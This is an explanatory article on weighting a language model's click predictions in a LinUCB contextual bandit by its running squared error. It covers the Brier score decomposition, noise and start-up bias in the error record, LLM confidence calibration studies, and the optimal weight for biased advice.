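# Weighting a language model's advice by its measured calibration error, and where such gating fails

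## The setting: a learner, an advisor and a weight

Calibration gating is a method for combining a learning algorithm (the learner) with the predictions of a large language model (the advisor). The learner makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and improves from the outcomes. The advisor predicts outcomes the learner never sees, and the learner counts each prediction as a fraction of a real observation. A rule called the gate sets that fraction by comparing the advisor's earlier predictions with what happened, giving new predictions less weight as the measured error grows. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, April 2026) sets out the method and reports a news experiment in which the gate did worse than a fixed weight.

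### Choosing one article in five

Suppose a news site has five candidate articles for one prominent place on its page. When a reader arrives, the site has some record of what that reader clicked before. It shows one of the five, and the reader either clicks it or moves on. The site never finds out whether the reader would have clicked one of the other four.

This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The articles are the arms, the information about the reader and articles is the context, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The learner has to divide its rounds between exploitation, playing the arm that looks best so far, and exploration, playing an uncertain arm to learn more about it.

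Researchers score learners by their regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm:

R_T = Σ (r*_t − r_t), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here r*_t is the expected reward of the best arm in round t and r_t is the reward the learner received. If the best article for a reader has a 12% chance of a click and the site shows one with a 4% chance, the round adds 0.08 to the expected regret. Experimenters can compute this number on recorded or simulated data, but not on a live site, where the best article is unknown.

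The learner that Pershin and colleagues build on is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed for Yahoo's front page. In a replay of more than 33 million recorded events it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context. LinUCB keeps a separate ridge regression for each arm, that is, a linear regression with a penalty that holds the coefficients near zero while data are few. The context is a list of numbers x. For each arm a the learner stores a matrix A_a, which accumulates the contexts in which it played the arm, and a vector b_a, which accumulates the rewards it received there. After playing arm a in context x and receiving reward r, it makes two updates:

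A_a ← A_a + x xᵀ

b_a ← b_a + r x

The arm's estimated reward in a new context x is xᵀA_a⁻¹b_a. The learner adds an uncertainty bonus, α√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x), which is large when it has rarely played the arm in contexts like x and shrinks as it plays the arm in such contexts more often. A larger constant α makes the learner explore more. In each round, the learner plays the arm with the highest sum of estimate and bonus.

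At the start, every estimate is zero, so the learner's first choices are close to random. Regret grows linearly until there are enough clicks for the regressions to distinguish the arms. This period is called the cold start. On a news site it never quite ends because, as Li and colleagues observed, articles come and go and many visitors have no history.

### What a language model can add

In the experiment by Pershin and colleagues, the learner receives reading histories and article titles as hashed vectors, which are lists of numbers in which each word is mapped to a position. The learner therefore has to discover from clicks that "smartphone" is related to "technology". A language model reads the words themselves, so it can predict that a reader of technology news is unlikely to click on a recap of local sports, even if nobody has seen the recap yet. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions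 Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists prior knowledge, reward predictions and richer descriptions of the context among the things language models now supply to bandit algorithms.

A test on a running service found evidence that this kind of knowledge shortens the cold start. The comics platform NAVER WEBTOON shows people other readers' comments to interest them in a title, and a new comment has no click record. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score each comment and entered the score into the bandit as if 40 people had already seen the comment. Their test ran for four weeks in March and April 2026, with about 595,000 users in each of three groups. Comments with 10 to 49 earlier showings drew 9.51% more clicks per showing than in the control group.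 The difference was not significant for comments with fewer than ten earlier showings, and neither was the 1.48% gain over all showings.

The third group received a different set of scores, which favoured comments that highlighted what was distinctive about a title. These scores also raised clicks on comments with 10 to 49 showings, by 7.76%, but lowered clicks overall by 5.68%. People who did click read slightly more often, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Both sets of scores had the same weight of 40 showings, however well they predicted clicks. Real clicks could dilute the scores only slowly, because the system counted only the last seven days, in which the median comment had 12 showings.

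The first designs of this kind also fixed the weight in advance. In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) asked a language model for the preferences of invented users and trained LinUCB on the answers before the first real user arrived. This cut early regret by 14–17% in a simulated marketing task and by 19–20% on real survey data. LOLA, also from 2024, treats a predicted click rate as a fixed number of extra samples and tunes that number on past data. Pershin and colleagues consider it the method closest to their own. The approach is still in use in *LLM-PriorCB*, a 2026 design that turns a language model's reward estimates into starting values for each arm before online learning begins.

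A weight chosen beforehand multiplies good and bad advice alike. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took GPT-4o's simulated answers to a survey about COVID-19 vaccines and reversed a growing share of them before training LinUCB. With 10,000 simulated answers, the training cut regret by 11.5% when none were reversed, by 7.5% when 30% were reversed and by 3% at 40%, but raised it by 7.8% at 50%. With only 1,000 simulated answers, the training cut regret by less when none were reversed (7.8%) and raised it by less at 50% (3.9%). The number of simulated answers acts as a weight, and the right number depends on how good the advice is, which is hard to know before deployment. On a survey about travel destinations, 3,000 answers from the model Qwen 3 raised regret by 2.4% even with none reversed. A gate is meant to estimate the quality of the advice during operation.

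### A prediction as a fraction of an observation

To take advice in small doses, Pershin and colleagues feed the learner pseudo-observations. A pseudo-observation is the advisor's predicted reward r̂ for an arm that the learner did not play, and it enters both of LinUCB's sums with a weight w below 1:

A_a ← A_a + w x xᵀ

b_a ← b_a + w r̂ x

A real observation has w = 1. In the simplest case, the context is the number 1, and the ridge penalty and α are both 1. Suppose the site has shown an article four times and one reader clicked. Then A = 1 + 4 = 5 and b = 1, so the estimated click rate is 1/5 = 0.20 and the bonus is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. If the advisor then predicts 0.6 and the weight is 0.3, A rises to 5.3 and b to 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.18. The estimate becomes 0.223 and the bonus 0.434, so the article's total rises from 0.647 to 0.657. A real click would have raised the estimate to 0.333.

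The bonus shrinks whatever the advisor predicts. If the advisor had predicted 0.20, the same as the learner's own estimate, the estimate would not have changed, but the total would have dropped to 0.634. Advice therefore reduces exploration of an arm as well as shifting its estimate, and the learner can come to treat an article as familiar when hardly anyone has seen it.

A single update of this size matters little, but each unplayed arm gets one every round. Over 100 rounds with five arms, an arm that the learner plays 20 times receives 80 pseudo-observations. At a constant weight of 0.1, they count as much as 8 real observations, a little over a quarter of the arm's record. If the advisor overrates the arm by 0.1 throughout, the estimate ends up about 0.03 too high. Underrating can do more damage, because the learner then plays the arm less often and advice makes up a larger share of its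 record.

### One round, and the gate

The protocol of Pershin and colleagues has six steps per round, which begin once LinUCB has picked an arm:

1. Probe: the advisor predicts the reward of the picked arm, before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Play: the site shows the article, observes whether the reader clicks, and updates the learner with weight 1.
3. Score: the advisor predicts the rewards of the arms that the learner did not play.
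4. Weigh: the gate computes the weight w_t.
5. Inject: each prediction from step 3 enters the learner as a pseudo-observation with weight w_t.
6. Record: the squared difference between the probe and the actual reward goes into the record of the advisor's errors.

The probe has to come before the outcome is revealed, because a language model with the outcome in its prompt could repeat it, and the measured error would then not reflect the accuracy of its forecasts for the other arms. The probe also has to concern the played arm, since only that arm's outcome is observed. In the news experiment, one query covers steps 1 and 3. The prompt contains the titles of the last ten articles the reader clicked and of the five candidates, and the advisor returns five click probabilities. One serves as the probe and the other four become pseudo-observations. The pseudocode in the same paper moves step 6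 ahead of step 4, so the weight already reflects the current round's error. In the order listed above, the weight lags by one round.

The gate itself is one line:

w_t = λ · exp(−η E_t)

In this formula, w_t is the weight of the advice in round t, λ is the base weight the advice would get at zero error, E_t is the running error (a moving average of the advisor's recent squared errors), and η is the sharpness, which sets how fast the weight falls as the running error rises. (Pershin and colleagues also write λ for LinUCB's ridge penalty, an unrelated quantity.) The exponential equals 1 when the error is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows, so the weight never exceeds λ. In the gated news experiment λ was 0.3, so each prediction from even a flawless advisor would have counted for less than a third of a real click.

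The formula also doesn't depend on the round number, so an advisor with a steady error keeps a steady weight no matter how much real data the learner has gathered. Pershin and colleagues describe other schedules that reduce the weight as the rounds go on, and hybrids that multiply such a schedule by the gate, but they tested the gate without this reduction.

### Calibration and accuracy

In forecasting, calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated advisor gives many articles a 30% chance of being clicked, readers click about 30% of them. Accuracy is how close the predictions come to individual outcomes, and an advisor can be well calibrated but inaccurate, or the reverse.

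In the news data, the reader clicked an article in about 38% of rounds, an average of 7.6% per candidate. An advisor that gave every article a 7.6% chance would be calibrated but no help in choosing between them. Another might give 60% to articles that readers click 30% of the time, and 20% to articles that they click 5% of the time. Its probabilities would be far off, but a site that followed its ranking would show the better article. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how automated systems can adjust their dependence on language models, treat calibration, the concentration of the forecasts and their overall score as measures of different things. The gate's running error is a squared error, which depends on more than calibration, so the name "calibration gating" is too narrow.

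### Other ways to rely less on an advisor

Lowering the weight is one of several ways a system can handle an advisor that may be unreliable. Samani and Atkeson distinguish six dimensions of reliance, and the news site could in principle use any of them.

| Dimension | What the system decides | On the news site |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the language model or another source supplies the contribution | Take click forecasts from the advisor or from an editor |
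| Influence | How much weight the contribution gets | Count a forecast as 0.3 of an observation, or as 0.1 |
| Invocation | When to ask for a new contribution | Query the advisor only about new articles |
| Oversight | Whether to check a contribution before using it | Have an editor review forecasts before the learner receives them |
| Persistence | Whether a contribution already in use stays in use | Remove old pseudo-observations once real clicks arrive |
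| Latitude | Which options the language model may choose from | Accept only forecasts below a fixed ceiling |

Calibration gating changes influence but not the other five. Changing influence requires other information to combine with the advice, and the learner has that in its real clicks. Since invocation stays the same, the site pays for a query in every round even when the weight is close to zero, about 74,000 input tokens per 100 rounds in the news experiment. Samani and Atkeson warn that a system which rarely uses a language model with a poor record would not detect an improvement in the model. Under calibration gating, the probe keeps testing the advisor at any weight, so the weight can rise again if the model improves.

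The omission does the most harm through persistence, because a pseudo-observation stays in A_a and b_a at the weight it had on entry. If the advisor's errors become apparent in round 60, the gate can give new advice less weight, but the bad predictions from the first 59 rounds remain in the learner's estimates until real clicks outweigh them.

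## Measuring the advisor's error while the system runs

A gate can give bad advice less weight only after its record shows that the advice is bad. Pershin and colleagues build that record from the probe, which is the advisor's prediction in each round for the article the site is about to show.

### From one prediction to a running error

The system should store each probe exactly as the advisor produced it. Samani and Atkeson illustrate why with a study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, rising to 88 after a checker returned the faulty plans for revision. The second figure measures the performance of GPT-4 and the checker together. Similarly, a site that trims extreme forecasts before scoring them measures the combined performance of the advisor and the trimming.

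The error of the round is the squared difference between the prediction r̂_t and the reward r_t:

e_t = (r̂_t − r_t)²

With a forecast of 0.2, the error is 0.04 if the reader does not click and 0.64 if the reader does. The running error then moves a small step towards the new value:

E_t = βE_{t−1} + (1 − β)e_t

The constant β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past errors have in the running error. Pershin and colleagues use 0.95, so each new running error is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the latest error. If the running error were 0.070, a round without a click would lower it to 0.0685, and a round with a click would raise it to 0.0985.

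An error's weight shrinks by 5% each round. The newest error has a weight of 0.05, the one before it 0.0475, and the next 0.0451. The half-life of an error's weight is ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 rounds. If the advisor suddenly got worse, perhaps because its provider had changed the model, the running error would on average reflect half of the change after about 14 rounds and 90% after 45.

A short memory also means that the record is based on little data. Its effective sample size is the number of equally weighted errors whose plain average would fluctuate as much as the record does. Once the record has been running for a while, this number settles at (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 39 for β = 0.95, and running the site longer does not increase it.

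### The first rounds

Pershin and colleagues start the running error at E_0 = 0, the value for a flawless advisor. It then rises toward the advisor's real error, on average closing a share 1 − βᵗ of the gap after t rounds. With β = 0.95, that is 5% after one round, 40% after ten, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. An advisor with no record therefore gets more weight than it will later, unless it turns out to be nearly perfect.

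The effect is easy to see with an advisor that answers 0.5 for every article, because its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the reader clicks. With the settings of the gated news experiment (λ = 0.3, η = 10), its advice should have a weight of 0.025. Instead, the gate sets the weight to 0.265 in the first round, and it is still 0.060 in the twentieth. For an article the site has not shown in those 20 rounds, the advisor's predictions together count as much as about 2.5 real observations, when they should count as much as half of one.

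The standard correction divides by the share of the distance covered:

Ê_t = E_t / (1 − βᵗ)

For the advisor that always answers 0.5, the corrected error is 0.25 from the first round on. The correction takes almost no computation and removes the bias entirely, but the early estimates still rest on few forecasts. In round 1 the corrected error is just the error of the first forecast, so a forecast of 0.2 gives either 0.04 or 0.64, depending on the outcome. After 20 rounds the effective sample size is about 18.

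To avoid those jumps, a designer can leave the formula uncorrected and start E_0 at a higher value. Starting at the error of a forecaster that always predicts the average click rate treats a new advisor as uninformative until its predictions show otherwise. A much higher start, such as 0.25, is safer against a bad advisor, but it limits a good advisor's influence during the cold start, when the learner has the most to gain from its advice.

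### What the squared error contains

Pershin and colleagues use "calibration error" to mean the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes of 0 or 1. On a news site, calibration usually makes up only a small part of the score.

Suppose two kinds of article are equally common. Readers click the popular kind 14% of the time and the unpopular kind 1.2% of the time, which averages to 7.6%, the rate in the news data. A perfect forecaster knows each article's kind and states exactly these probabilities, but it still makes errors because nobody can know whether a particular reader will click. For an event with probability p, the expected squared error of the correct forecast is p(1 − p). That is 0.120 for the popular articles and 0.012 for the unpopular ones, and the average, 0.066, is the noise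 floor of the problem.

A second forecaster predicts 7.6% every time and scores 0.070. A third, an advisor, always tells the two kinds apart but doubles every probability, to 28% and 2.4%. It scores 0.076, the worst of the three, although its forecasts contain far more information than the constant one.

Suppose a site simply showed whichever of five candidates had the highest forecast, and each candidate was equally likely to be of either kind. With the doubling advisor, readers would click 13.6% of the time, exactly as with the perfect forecaster. With the constant forecast, they would click 7.6% of the time. (Doubling does some harm to a learner that mixes predictions with real clicks, because it makes articles the learner has not played look better than those it has. The ranking among the predictions is still right.)

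Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three terms that explain this result:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, one groups the rounds by the forecast the advisor gave. Let p_k be the k-th forecast value, n_k the number of rounds in which the advisor used it, f_k the share of those rounds in which readers clicked, f̄ the overall click rate and N the number of rounds. Then:

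reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − p_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f̄)²

uncertainty = f̄(1 − f̄)

The reliability term measures calibration error, so a higher value is worse. It is zero when every forecast matches the click rate that follows it, and it grows with the mismatch. The resolution term lowers the score, and it is larger when click rates differ more between the advisor's forecasts. The uncertainty term depends only on how often readers click, so the advisor cannot change it.

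| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two kinds | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True click rates | 14% and 1.2% | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0702 | 0.0661 |
| Constant base rate | 7.6% for both | 0 | 0 | 0.0702 | 0.0702 |
| Doubled click rates | 28% and 2.4% | 0.0099 | 0.0041 | 0.0702 | 0.0760 |

The doubling advisor has the same resolution as the perfect forecaster. It scores worse than the constant forecast because its penalty for doubling, 0.0099, is more than twice what it gains from distinguishing between the articles.

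Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation of the same terms, as differences between scores. Replacing each of the advisor's forecasts with the click rate that followed it changes 28% to 14% and 2.4% to 1.2%, and lowers the score from 0.0760 to 0.0661. This drop is the reliability term. The resolution is the constant forecast's score, 0.0702, minus the corrected score.

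Poor resolution is a worse fault than poor reliability. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical adjustment can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. For example, no adjustment to a constant forecast of 7.6% will separate popular articles from unpopular ones. An advisor with high resolution can still give bad advice before it is adjusted. One that swapped the two kinds, giving 1.2% to the popular articles and 14% to the unpopular ones, would also have a resolution of 0.0041, but a site that followed it would show the wrong articles. This advisor's Brier score would be 0.083, only 0.007 worse than that of the useful advisor.

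Because of the noise floor, the gate also uses a different quantity from the one that justifies it. Pershin and colleagues derive a best weight that falls as the advisor's systematic bias and random error grow, both measured relative to the article's expected reward, and they write that E_t tracks the sum of the squared bias and the variance. But the system observes clicks rather than expected rewards, so E_t also includes the randomness of the clicks. In the example, the squared bias plus the variance is 0 for the perfect forecaster and 0.0099 for the doubling advisor. Their running errors would settle around 0.066 and 0.076, so 87% of the doubling advisor's running error is noise that no advisor could avoid.

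In the news experiment, the running error settled between 0.05 and 0.08. Pershin and colleagues took this as a sign that the advisor's predictions were consistently close to the outcomes, but the error was low mostly because clicks are rare. If readers clicked the played articles at about the average rate of 7.6%, predicting 7.6% every time would have given a running error of about 0.070, which is in the same range.

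### Calibrated without knowing anything

Measuring reliability alone, instead of the Brier score, would fit the gate's name better but work worse. In the example, the constant forecast would get a perfect reliability score, and only the doubling advisor would get a bad one. The gate would therefore give full weight to a forecast that does not distinguish between articles.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a simpler case in which rain falls every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, knows as much as the first but is the only one of the three to fail a calibration test.

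The constant forecasts in these examples are calibrated because the long-run frequency is stable. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can be calibrated even when the world is changing and unpredictable. They treated forecasting as a game in which the forecaster picks a method and Nature picks the sequence of events. Some methods that use random numbers can bring the stated probabilities as close as one likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence. These methods use only their own past forecasts and the outcomes that followed, so they need no understanding of the weather or the news.

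The random numbers are essential. Without them, an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and controls the weather can work out the next forecast and choose the opposite outcome, sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster can prevent this by drawing at random between neighbouring values, such as 49% and 51%, because the adversary has to choose the weather before the draw. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that the calibration error of existing randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, and prove that this rate is the best possible in general. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

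Although a language model is unlikely to run such a procedure against a news site, the theorem shows that any forecaster can have a good calibration record, so the record is not evidence that the forecaster knows something. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test expertise by the Brier score instead. The squared error that Pershin and colleagues chose is therefore a better signal than the calibration error they named it after, though it can still rank an advisor with useful knowledge below one with none.

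Changing the formula for the error does not solve the problem either. Foster and Hart (2026) showed in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster calibrated under the squared error is calibrated under every other bounded proper scoring rule, meaning any bounded rule under which a forecaster expects the smallest loss by stating the true probability. But which of two forecasters appears to know more can depend on the rule. In one of their examples, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one does at least as well as the other under the squared error but worse under a different rule. They also point out that each decision problem has its own scoring rule, which is the loss from acting on the forecasts. For a site that shows the article with the highest forecast, the doubling advisor loses nothing under that rule, but the gate measures a different loss.

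Murphy's three terms are also hard to estimate during a run, because they require several rounds with the same forecast and a language model can return almost any number. If every forecast value occurs only once, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the reliability term equals the whole Brier score and the split is meaningless. Grouping similar forecasts helps, but it takes many rounds. Over 100 rounds with ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster on this site would get a reliability penalty of about 0.007 by chance alone, not far below the doubling advisor's real one.

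### Noise in the running error

The differences in the table are averages over very many rounds. The gate's measurement uses the equivalent of 39 rounds of data, and clicks are rare, so the measurement in any round can be far from the average.

Take an advisor that forecasts 0.2 for articles that readers click 8% of the time. Its squared error is 0.04 in 92% of rounds and 0.64 in the other 8%, which averages to 0.088. The standard deviation of a single error is

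0.6 × √(0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.163

Dividing by √39 gives the standard deviation of the running error, about 0.026, so readings of 0.062 and 0.114 would both be unremarkable for this advisor. Yet the perfect forecaster and the doubling advisor in the earlier example differ by only 0.010.

Most of the movement in this advisor's running error comes from individual clicks. Each click raises the running error by 0.03 compared with a round without a click, and it then drifts down until the next one. Nearly one in five stretches of 20 rounds has no clicks, and such a stretch lowers the running error from 0.088 to 0.057. The gate would raise the weight of the advice after such a stretch and lower it after a few readers click in quick succession, although the advisor has not changed in either case.

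A longer memory reduces the noise. With β = 0.99, the effective sample size is 199 and the standard deviation falls to 0.012, but the half-life rises to 69 rounds, so the gate responds slowly to real changes. The start-up bias also gets worse, and after 20 rounds the uncorrected record would be only 18% of the true error. Even 199 rounds are too few to distinguish the doubling advisor's error of 0.076 from the constant forecast's 0.070. If the site kept a plain average of the advisor's errors, it would need about 2,500 rounds before that gap was twice the standard error, and the news experiment ran for only 100. Subtracting the error that a constant forecast would have made in the same rounds removes part of the noise, since a rare click produces a large error in both forecasts.

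The errors also come only from articles the learner chose to play, so they are not a random sample of the advisor's predictions.

### Asking the advisor how sure it is

A language model can also output a confidence score, which is available without waiting for clicks. The score can vary by article, whereas the running error gives all four predictions in a round the same weight. Pershin and colleagues collected a confidence score with every prediction but did not use it, and they suggest scaling the weight by it in future work.

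In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what share of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. Each answer had to include an interval with a stated 95% chance of containing the true value. The intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. More capable models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Higher effort made the intervals wider but did not significantly improve their coverage.

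Hobor and colleagues repaired the intervals with conformal prediction, which widens new intervals based on earlier errors on questions with known answers. They report that the intervals become two to five times as wide, but their formula adds that many interval widths on each side of the estimate, which makes them four to ten times as wide. The method also needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject, and a site that has those answers can measure the advisor's error directly.

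Overconfidence across the board would be simple to correct if a model were at least more confident when it was closer to the truth. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models meet that condition, using 178 statistics about health, company finance and jobs, and six models that are now a generation or more old. A model's uncertainty was a good guide to its accuracy on the health data, but not reliably on the other two subjects. Changing the prompt or the reasoning effort made no material difference. The estimates were still about as informative as five real observations. With o4-mini, combining the model's estimate with five real data points beat the data points alone in about 70% of cases.

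In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) found the same weakness when they asked models to estimate regression coefficients. The models' stated ranges contained between 10% and 100% of the true values, depending on the problem. They also tested the common workaround of asking repeatedly and comparing the answers. The errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even across reworded prompts and two vendors, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Most of these tests used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the figures for stronger models could differ.

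Newer models have improved on some tasks. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about land change in satellite images, and Claude Opus 5.5's confidence separated right from wrong answers moderately well. When one right answer was paired with one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence in 79% of pairs, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Sol. But models differed greatly in how often they stated high confidence. Opus 5.5 stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. A rule that multiplied an advisor's weight by its stated confidence would favour Gemini 3 Flash because it tends to state higher numbers.

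On harder tasks, a model's more confident answers may not even be more accurate. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which of several texts came from a teenager. Confidence and correctness had a weak positive correlation for Claude Fable 5 (0.12) and a negative one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, which tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 reported nearly the same confidence every time, around 88 out of 100. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering models from six laboratories, found 167 wrong answers when the relevant evidence was buried in other material. In 120 of those (72%), the stated confidence was about 80 or more out of 100.

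None of these studies covers click predictions, where a model's confidence might be more informative. The site could find out by recording the stated confidence with each probe and checking, separately for each model, whether squared error falls as confidence rises. Single clicks are noisy, so this would take far more than 100 rounds.

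## Turning the error into a weight and setting its sharpness

Pershin and colleagues chose an exponential, which is one of many rules that lower the weight as the error grows. To compare these rules, a designer first needs to know what weight the advice deserves, which a short calculation gives for a single article.

### The best weight for one article

Suppose the site wants to estimate an article's click rate. It has n real outcomes, which scatter around the true rate with variance σ², and m predictions from the advisor. Every prediction is off by the same amount b, the bias, plus an independent random error with variance τ². Without the ridge penalty, the learner's estimate is a weighted average:

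(sum of outcomes + w × sum of predictions) / (n + mw)

Its mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance:

MSE(w) = [nσ² + mw²(τ² + mb²)] / (n + mw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w* = σ² / (τ² + mb²)

At this weight, the mean squared error is σ²/(n + mw*), the same as n + mw* real outcomes would give, so each prediction is worth w* real outcomes.

For example, a site has shown an article 20 times, and the advisor has made 80 predictions about it. If σ² is 0.07, as in the news data, and the bias and the typical random error are both 0.1, then w* = 0.07 / (0.01 + 80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.086, so the 80 predictions together count as much as about 7 outcomes.

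| Weight of each prediction | Typical error of the estimated click rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 percentage points |
| 0.086 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 8.1 |

In this example, any weight above 0.26 is worse than ignoring the advice.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for combining a real survey with a language model's answers. It expresses the weight as the model's share of the final estimate, which here is mw/(n + mw). In the paper's example, the survey estimate has a variance of 0.0025, while the model's has a variance of only 0.0001 but a bias of 0.10. The model's best share is 0.20. An analyst who considered only the variances would give it a share of 0.96, resulting in a mean squared error of 0.0093, nearly four times that of the survey alone.

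The formula multiplies the bias term by m because every prediction has the same bias. Averaging removes most of the random error in 80 predictions but leaves the bias unchanged. However many predictions the advisor makes, their total worth mw* stays below σ²/b². On the news site, that ceiling is 78 outcomes for a bias of 0.03, 7 for a bias of 0.1, and less than one for a bias of 0.3. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) describes the same limit in model training. When developers simply pool real and surrogate data, adding enough surrogate data makes the model no better than one trained on surrogate data alone.

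Random errors that recur from one prediction to the next also act like bias. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the τ² in the formula becomes τ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Zou and Liu found almost perfectly correlated errors in repeated answers to the same question, so those errors hardly cancel. Errors in predictions about one article for different readers may be less correlated.

The advice should get more weight when outcomes are noisier, because each real outcome then provides less information about the click rate. If readers clicked half the time, σ² would be 0.25 instead of 0.07, and the best weight in the example would rise from 0.086 to 0.31.

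Good advice can also warrant a weight above 1. A single outcome is either 0 or 1, so it is a rough measurement of a click rate near 8%. One forecast that is typically within 3 percentage points of the true rate is worth 0.07/0.0009 ≈ 78 outcomes. Similarly, the US FDA notes in its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials that data borrowed from earlier trials can count as more patients than actually supplied them, if outcomes vary more in the new population.

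*LOLA* (2024), by Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, set a very large weight by tuning. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8b, to predict click rates for headlines from the site Upworthy, and set aside 10% of the data to decide how many showings a prediction should count for. They tried values from 600 to 1,400, and 1,000 worked best. By the formula, a weight of 1,000 suits a prediction whose typical error is about 1/32 of the standard deviation of a single outcome, which is less than half a percentage point if 2% of readers click. In simulations on other headlines, the method earned 6.95% more clicks than a bandit without advice when each headline had an average of 50 showings, and 2.23% more at 1,000 showings.

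For the NAVER WEBTOON test, Lee and Kang instead picked a weight of 40 showings from traffic logs so that the effect of the advice would be visible, and they did not optimise it. After n showings, the advice makes up about 40/(40 + n) of a comment's record. That is 77% for a comment with the median 12 showings, and half for a comment with 40, which is about the 75th percentile.

### Checking the published formula

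Pershin and colleagues justify their gate with a proposition that the best weight for the same kind of average is proportional to 1/(σ_LLM² + b²), where σ_LLM² is the variance called τ² above. The formula lacks the factor m on the squared bias, although their own expression for the bias of the estimate implies it. Their variance term also has σ², although n outcomes contribute nσ². Leaving σ² out of the weight does no harm while the outcome noise is constant, because the result is only a proportionality. But a constant of proportionality can't account for m, because m multiplies only the squared bias.

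Suppose one advisor has no bias and a random error with variance 0.02, while another has no random error and a bias of 0.141, so its squared bias is also 0.02. The proposition gives them equal weight. With 80 predictions for an article, however, the best weights are 3.5 for the first and 0.044 for the second, a factor of 80 apart.

The gate can't distinguish these advisors either, because its running error averages σ² + τ² + b², which is 0.09 for both. This sum includes the noise floor σ², so the gate also lowers an advisor's weight when outcomes become noisier, although the best weight rises. If the click rate rose from 7.6% to 50% for every article, the best weight would rise by a factor of 3.6. A perfect forecaster's running error would rise from 0.07 to 0.25, and with a sharpness of 10 the gate would cut its weight to a sixth of its previous value.

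### Schedules that fade with time

A designer can also make the weight depend on the round number t. Pershin and colleagues list four such schedules, one of them constant, along with the gate and hybrids that combine a schedule with the gate. The table uses λ = 0.3, a time scale s of 20 rounds, η = 10 and a steady running error of 0.07. The totals are for an article that receives a prediction in every round.

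| Schedule | Weight in round t | Round 20 | Round 100 | Total over 1,000 rounds | Fades to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | λ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 300 | No |
| Inverse | λ · s/(t + s) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 23 | Yes |
| Power, with p = 2 | λ · (s/(t + s))^p | 0.075 | 0.008 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Exponential in time | λ · exp(−t/s) | 0.11 | 0.002 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Error-gated | λ · exp(−ηE_t) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 149 | No |
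| Hybrid of inverse and gate | λ · s/(t + s) · exp(−ηE_t) | 0.074 | 0.025 | 12 | Yes |

The weight w* does not depend on n, the number of real outcomes. As real outcomes accumulate, the advice's share of the average falls even if each prediction keeps the same weight. The usual argument for fading, that the learner needs less advice as it gathers real data, therefore doesn't justify lowering that weight. A better reason to lower it is a growing number of predictions, because their shared bias limits their combined value.

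The formula even suggests a schedule. After m predictions, the total weight should be mσ²/(τ² + mb²). To stay close to that total, each new prediction should add about σ²τ²/(τ² + mb²)². This is the power schedule with p = 2, a base weight of σ²/τ² and a time scale of τ²/b², counted in predictions for the article instead of rounds. (It is only approximately optimal, since the early predictions keep more weight than the later ones.)

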